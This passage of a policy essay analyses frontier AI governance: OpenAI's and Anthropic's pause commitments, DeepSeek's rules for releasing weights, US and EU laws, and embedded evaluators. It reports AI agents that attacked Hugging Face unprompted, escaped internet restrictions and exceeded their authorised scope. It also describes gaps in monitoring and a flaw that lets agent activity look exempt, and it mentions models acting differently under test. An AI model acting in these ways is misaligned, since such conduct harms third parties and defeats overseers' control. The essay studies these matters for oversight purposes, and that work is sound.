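OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Some critics thought it should have halted development before August. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several specialists believed the models behind the Hugging Face attack were already Critical. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this followed from a plain reading of the framework, since the models had kept up the attack over a weekend without direction. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and promised a technical report instead.

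The Midas Project's founder also saw how OpenAI might disagree. One version of the threshold requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind. The other version, which requires a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, fits the incident better, but only if Hugging Face was well defended. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as High, but it did not mention the research model, which was more capable than Sol. The charge is plausible, and OpenAI could have answered it more convincingly by publishing its assessment of the research model.

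At the High level, OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards against a misaligned model used heavily inside the company. In February, critics said OpenAI had skipped these for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyberattack. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work alone for long periods, which that model had not been shown to do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked alone for days, so OpenAI can no longer rely on that answer.

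OpenAI later said that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the company had suitable protection and failed to use it where it was needed.

OpenAI replies that the safeguards required for Astra were in place before the release. Its conduct in August is harder to reconcile with its promise to halt development, because some development continued after 7 August. OpenAI could argue that "cannot rule out" does not count as reaching the Critical level. It could also argue that the halt lasts only until it has *specified* its standards, which is much quicker than meeting them. On that reading, the security requirements it announced on 7 August could have ended the halt on the day it began.

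This may satisfy the letter of the rule, but most readers of "halt further development" would have expected development to stop. The standard for release is also loose. OpenAI wrote it, tested Astra against it and concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the same phrase its framework uses for models at the High level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected that the phrase could apply to any dangerous capability and doesn't specify how sure the company must be.

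### Restricting a model for its behaviour

Astra went on sale even though it had reached the highest capability level. OpenAI shelved the October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Vetting customers would not have solved the problem, since an honest customer would have received the same unreliable model. Holding the model back was sensible, and no capability threshold was needed to justify it.

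OpenAI's widest pause also followed an incident. After the escape of 20 September, the company paused all training and testing of its most capable models with tools, and other tool use by those models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI later resumed training.

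The September pause went much further than the company's response to the Critical finding in August. That makes some sense, since an incident is harder to dispute than a test score, and a weakness in the research environment affects every model that runs there, while a capability rating applies to only one.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to have a stronger written commitment. Under its 2025 policy, if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would temporarily weaken the model or postpone its release, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). In February of that year, safety staff warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic was about to close a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion, and its rivals were releasing models of their own. Amodei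 ordered more tests anyway. After almost a week, the team decided that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision to run more tests "painful", although it delayed the release by only a few days.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new position is candid, and a promise that a company would abandon under pressure doesn't protect anybody. But it removes the commitment in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

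Nine months later, Anthropic voluntarily delayed a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers will hold a model back "when something looks wrong".

News reports disagree about what Amodei delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's public release. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, describes a delay to pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Amodei's essay supports the second account. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The reports probably differ because the essay also mentions two other holds. Anthropic paused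 the general release of some new models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and it limited staff use of one model while it continued testing.

The extra time is for protecting the weights and improving alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

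Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training begins. Anthropic's October filing for a stock market listing had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the November announcement was only partly new. But the filing is also a reason to believe the company, as Tech Trenches accepts, because a false statement to investors can have legal consequences. Tech Trenches also complains that Anthropic kept launching products, including Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Those launches are consistent with the delay, but they show how narrow it was, since postponing the next model does not address misuse of the current ones.

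### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may still use it for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei sees the wait as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement. The wait would give researchers some time to study a model before it influences the next one.

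Suppose a company takes 20 weeks to produce each generation of models, and a two-week wait holds up all of that work. Each generation would then take 22 weeks, which is 10% longer. If AI cut the 20 weeks to four, the same wait would raise the total to six, which is 50% longer. A fixed wait therefore causes a larger percentage slowdown the more AI speeds up development. The real effect would be smaller, because staff and older models could continue the research during the wait.

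Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. Even an honest company would find this difficult, because a better method of finding mistakes in a model's code might make the model both safer and better at AI research. A two-week wait is also short for studying a model that may behave differently when it recognises a test. Amodei says that Anthropic could lengthen the wait over time, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

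### Why published weights change the decision

A developer can't recall published weights or repair their safeguards afterwards, so it needs to be much surer that a model is safe before publishing its weights than before offering the model from its own computers.

In December 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights, set out conditions for doing so. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model through its website or API and whether to let people download it. Before publishing weights, it plans to test the model with its online service's protections switched off, because a downloaded copy may not include them.

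DeepSeek will assess each model in four areas, namely cyberattack, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Inc. Russia describes three levels, which depend on how the model compares with its rivals:

| Level | Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open models, but below the best closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee, possibly with a staged release |
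| L3 | Equal to or above the best closed models in at least one area | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

If DeepSeek can't show a safety margin at L3, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities. It could still offer the model online.

These levels measure a model's rank among its current rivals, so they can hide a growing danger, just as a baseline updated every year can. Suppose a score of 60 on some test means a model can help with serious attacks. If the best closed model scores 50, a DeepSeek model that scores 55 is at L3. A year later, the best closed model scores 90, and a new DeepSeek model scores 80, ahead of every open rival. The new model is only at L2, although it is far more dangerous than the earlier one. As closed models improve, DeepSeek could publish the weights of increasingly capable models without having to meet its strictest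 condition.

Outsiders may also find it hard to judge the safety margin. In the passage quoted in Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek commits only to documenting the margin internally. The company also says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. The policy is still better than deciding case by case without stated conditions, but DeepSeek hasn't yet closed any model under it.

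As a compromise, a developer could weaken a model before publishing it. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks. Researchers and businesses still get most of the benefits of open weights. However, anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so the developer would need to test whether the lost ability can be restored cheaply.

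DeepSeek could lose business users if it stopped publishing the weights of its best models. Many businesses choose open models so that they can keep confidential data on their own computers, and Inc. Russia notes that these businesses could turn to Alibaba or Moonshot AI instead.

### Does it help if only one company holds back?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. But he thought American companies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). In November he still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He said leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than six to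 twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

Suppose a company has a three-month lead over its nearest rival. If it delays a dangerous model by six weeks, criminals have to wait six weeks longer for a model that can help them. A six-month delay makes them wait only three months longer, because the rival releases an equivalent model after three months. For the last three months of the delay, the public depends on the rival's safeguards, which may be worse.

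That argument is strong for misuse, because a criminal can switch suppliers, but much weaker for harm that a model does unasked. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance a year of a disastrous escape. The chance of at least one such escape in a year is about 9.6%. If one company stops until it has fixed its containment and the other four carry on, the chance falls to about 7.8%. The gain could disappear if the other four responded by taking more risks, or if the work moved to a less careful company. But the possibility that rivals' agents might escape too doesn't excuse a company whose own agents keep escaping.

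Keeping a company's best model off the market can also delay rivals if they learn by copying it. Qubit reports Anthropic's claim that people linked to Alibaba used 151 million exchanges with Claude to try to copy its abilities into Alibaba's own models. Defenders can also use a restricted release to find and repair flaws, which stay repaired after other models catch up.

Amodei also hopes other companies will follow Anthropic's example. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then usually become more interested in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to go faster by building ever more capable models. He thinks it could set a good example from second place. He wants Amodei to say whether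 he would support a pause that included every relevant developer. The question is fair because Amodei's worry about authoritarian states wouldn't apply to such a pause.

A leading company can probably wait for weeks by itself, but it will find it much harder to wait for months unless its rivals have to wait too. On the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher, though index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain part of the rise. But in October, Amodei wrote that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

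## Who decides, and can the decision be enforced?

If a company delays deploying a model, only a government can make its rivals delay too. For now, developers mostly decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a capability threshold, and most of the laws only require them to publish their own rules and follow them.

### How OpenAI decides

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 on terms that also allow the committee to halt a release that the company's own thresholds would permit.

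Everyone at OpenAI who can say no to a release either works for the company or helps to govern it. The leadership chooses the advisory group's members, and a release that the group opposes may be worth a great deal of money. The committee's directors are further from that pressure, but they depend on the staff for information, and the staff can be slow to notice a problem, as they were in July.

The conflict of interest can arise even when a company acts in good faith. If it would pay for only part of the damage from a disaster, it has reason to accept more risk than the public would, and competition adds to the pressure. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost".

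### What the laws demand

Companies know the most about their models, which is a decent argument for leaving much of the judgement to them. California's SB 53 follows this reasoning. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. The European Union gives its regulator more power.

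| Instrument | Trigger | Main demands | Can anyone stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designation by the European Commission | Assess and reduce systemic risks, test the model, report serious incidents, keep it secure | Yes, the Commission can |
| California, SB 53 | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; the fullest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | No regulator can; fines reach $1 million per violation |
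| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No regulator can; fines reach $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Being a "large frontier developer" | Publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year | Not through the audit, which only checks compliance |
| White House accord | Signing it | Have internal and external auditors assess safety | No |

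Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Act also deals mainly with models on the European market, so it is less certain to apply to a model that a company uses only internally, as was the case with one of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

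A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to meet the Act's duties. Signatories must assess loss of control as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. They promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, though they set most of the criteria themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code also requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models.

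SB 53 gives California some information about models that never go on sale. Charnock and colleagues note that developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law contains no such ban. Business Standard notes that neither law limits how quickly models can improve themselves.

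The size of a fine matters a lot. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $20 billion, and delaying a model would cost it $10 million a day. California's maximum fine for one violation equals less than two and a half hours of delay. The European maximum is $600 million, which equals 60 days. A company that thinks only about money would therefore have almost no reason to obey the Californian law if obeying meant a long delay. (It might still fear the publicity, or several fines at once.)

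The White House accord of September 2026 is only a promise, and companies that break it face no fines. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing". The accord does not rule out later regulation, and it may make turning an auditor away more embarrassing for a signatory.

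### Why laws count computing power and revenue

Legislators like these triggers because both numbers are available early and are hard to dispute. A developer can estimate the computing power before training starts, when there is no model to test, and can find its revenue in its accounts. A revenue threshold also exempts universities and small firms.

However, neither number measures danger. One reason, as Osogami complains, is that agents gain much of their ability from calculation during use. Another is that training methods improve. Suppose developers need a third as much computing power each year to train a model of the same ability. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year, already below the American triggers. After three years it would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and the European presumption would no longer apply either.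 A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers in a training run far below the limit.

A revenue test can also miss a dangerous developer, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell could have the world's most capable model and still be exempt from California's most extensive requirements.

These faults do limited damage as long as the computing-power threshold decides only who must write reports. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork. A law that used the same threshold to decide which models to ban would be much harder to defend. Computing power is probably best used to decide whose models to examine closely, and the European Commission's power to designate models below the threshold helps catch those it misses.

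### Audits and government tests

An audit checks whether a company has done what it said it would do. That is useful, but a company with a weak framework can pass. If its framework doesn't mention autonomous replication, the auditor may have nothing to check on the subject.

Government testers can look at the model directly, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Astra. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before deployment. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the federal government to have a testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

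Outside testers learn little about containment from testing the model, though, because they usually just send it requests over the internet. This shows them what the model can do, but not what the company's own agents can reach. If the company sets up a sandbox for visitors, it may differ from the ones its staff use when they are busy.

### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues propose "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's. Banks and nuclear plants already have inspectors on site. METR tried the idea at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring internal agents. Some agent activity was not monitored at all, and the tester found a flaw that could make other activity look exempt. METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone who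 didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

To judge containment, evaluators would need access to:

- the working sandboxes, with permission to have capable models try to escape from them;
- the rules for deciding which agents go in a sandbox, and evidence that staff follow them (Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents are sandboxed);
- the network's exits, so that they can test whether an agent that takes over a supporting service could reach the internet or another internal network;
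- each agent's permissions, credentials and computing power, including how it could get more and who would approve the increase;
- logs and alerts, to see whether anyone notices an escape and how long that takes.

Documents are a poor substitute for letting evaluators test a monitoring system themselves. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the tests from which agents broke into Hugging Face. The percentage would have reassured an evaluator who saw nothing else, but running a test agent through the system might have exposed the gap.

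Incomplete access limited the investigation at OpenAI after that break-in. The investigators could not query the model involved or inspect infrastructure data directly. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The visit grew from a planned two days to six, and analysing the records with AI cost roughly $400,000. Evaluators who already knew the systems could have started sooner and perhaps asked for the right data on the first day.

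Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to run continuously, because a company's systems keep changing. They also want the evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details, but not findings that merely embarrass it. Serious concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and eventually to a government if nobody dealt with them.

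That would make a weakness much harder to ignore, but it wouldn't give the evaluators power to stop anything. A voluntary scheme also puts the most open companies at a disadvantage, because their evaluators' notes might be used in court, while a company that let no evaluators in would have no such notes. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the report the public most needs to read.

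Anthropic has gone furthest so far. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to employees' since mid-October. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, alleges that the organisations likely to do such work have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. METR's findings in March were unflattering to the company, so the charge doesn't fit that case well. The general worry is still fair, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back or hired has a reason to soften criticism. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting a job at a bank they supervised, and a similar rule for AI evaluators would help.

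Public investigators can compel evidence, unlike invited outsiders. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes promises by incoming Democratic committee chairs to investigate AI companies, among other targets. A congressional committee can demand documents and question executives under oath, but it can't halt a deployment, and it usually investigates after the damage is done.

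### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed industry-wide limits. An American policy paper, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, sets out another approach.

| Proposal | How it would draw the line | Who would check | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Risk assessments, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models | Government agencies or testers they license, plus embedded evaluators | The government |
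| Altman and Brockman | Limits on how far a model's ability may exceed people's | Left open | Left open |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Hazard levels set by federal agencies | Federal examiners inside the companies | Not stated |

Amodei names five principles for a law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. According to HotAir's summary, a company would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally, or releasing it, and the government could block internal use or commercial release through a defined administrative process. The speed limit is the wait of 60 to 90 days already described, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

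Testers would also attack the protections around model weights, which seems necessary. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report that places the leading laboratories at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale, though Reuters could not verify the report.

This is by far the strongest of the company proposals, because it covers internal use and gives someone the power to say no. But it depends heavily on thresholds that nobody has written yet.

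OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. To pass the first limit, they would mostly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

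OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests, as the measure of capability. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)<sup>−1/n</sup>

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Raising that probability to 1/2 lowers the perplexity to 2, which is better.

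Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that changes smoothly as models improve, but companies can't easily compare their numbers. Models read text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, even though both models predicted the word equally well. Companies could correct for this by measuring per letter instead, but they would also have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

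Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. The verification problem is fixable, but the missing gains are more serious because reasoning over many steps makes an agent capable. Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

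*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) lists no author or issuing body, so it's unclear whether anyone who could carry it out supports it. Under its plan, federal agencies, including the standards institute NIST and the Department of Energy's laboratories, would publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control within six months. Each level would come with required safeguards. Dedicated federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models. Companies that concealed serious risks in AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could face penalties.

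The levels follow the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels used in American laboratories. Biosafety levels are appealing because they match the strength of the containment to the danger of what is inside. A public scale would also stop each company from setting its own threshold. But an AI model, unlike a gram of plutonium, may become more dangerous when someone gives it a better harness, so officials would have to rate it together with its tools and access, and rate it again whenever those changed.

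### What Congress might pass

A Senate draft bill in September already contained some of these ideas. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models, and a clause overriding state AI laws. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

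One of the main disputes is whether federal law should override state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing, and calls for a single federal statute. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asks Congress to set binding minimum standards and let states go further. A single federal rule would be simpler, but unless Congress passed a strong one, it would replace working state laws with something weaker.

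Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* says his bill would make developers suspend advanced work until regulators had set safety requirements, and would ban superintelligence permanently. Executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades. TechRadar points out that regulators would first need an enforceable definition of superintelligence, and would have to decide when improvements across many abilities amounted to it.

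From January, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 senators to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means at least 11 Republican senators and around 30 Republican representatives if every member voted. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* quotes one Republican senator, Ted Cruz, hoping for common ground on catastrophic risk.

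### The case against binding limits

Delaying a useful model can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Amodei, who wants limits, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Suppose a new model would save 10,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. A 60-day delay would mean about 1,600 more deaths. The delay would be worth it only if it lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by more than about 0.16 percentage points.

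Nobody can measure such a small change, so the calculation won't settle the argument. But it shows why limits should apply to few models and end once the developer has shown that its safeguards work. Older models could do some of the medical research in the meantime, which would reduce the loss.

Others doubt that the danger justifies special rules. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and need less sweeping measures. It finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition. That may well be true, but a threshold for cyberattack capability doesn't depend on volition, and the harm to the company whose systems the agents entered was the same either way. The essay also accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, and that governments need to account for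 AI's real risks. Its argument supports narrow, well-tested rules better than it supports having none.

Critics also fear that rules would protect the companies that ask for them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, warns that firms with many lawyers would help write the rules and then use them to keep competitors out, according to Freedom Bunker. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The revenue thresholds in American laws partly address the first concern by exempting small firms from most of the duties, but they would help less if a growing start-up needed a licence just as it began to compete. An administrative process with stated reasons, deadlines and appeals to a court would limit abuse by officials, though it would also slow down urgent decisions.

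Foreign competition is perhaps the hardest objection. A national law can keep a company that waits from falling behind domestic rivals by making them wait too, but it can't bind a Chinese laboratory working for the Chinese market. Suppose American companies take 20 weeks to produce each generation of models, and a mandatory 10-week wait holds up all of that work. They would then make 20 weeks' progress every 30 weeks, losing about four months' progress a year. If Chinese companies kept to the old pace, the American lead of six to twelve months that Amodei describes would last one and a half to three years.

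That is a cost, but it leaves some time. The lead would probably last longer, because some research would continue during the wait. Much depends on whether governments use the time to reach an agreement. The EU's rules already apply to any developer that sells in Europe, including Chinese ones. Business Standard reports that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop within a year a common framework for managing AI risks, including shared approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. The White House has also taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which could at least help each government find out when the other's agents have escaped.
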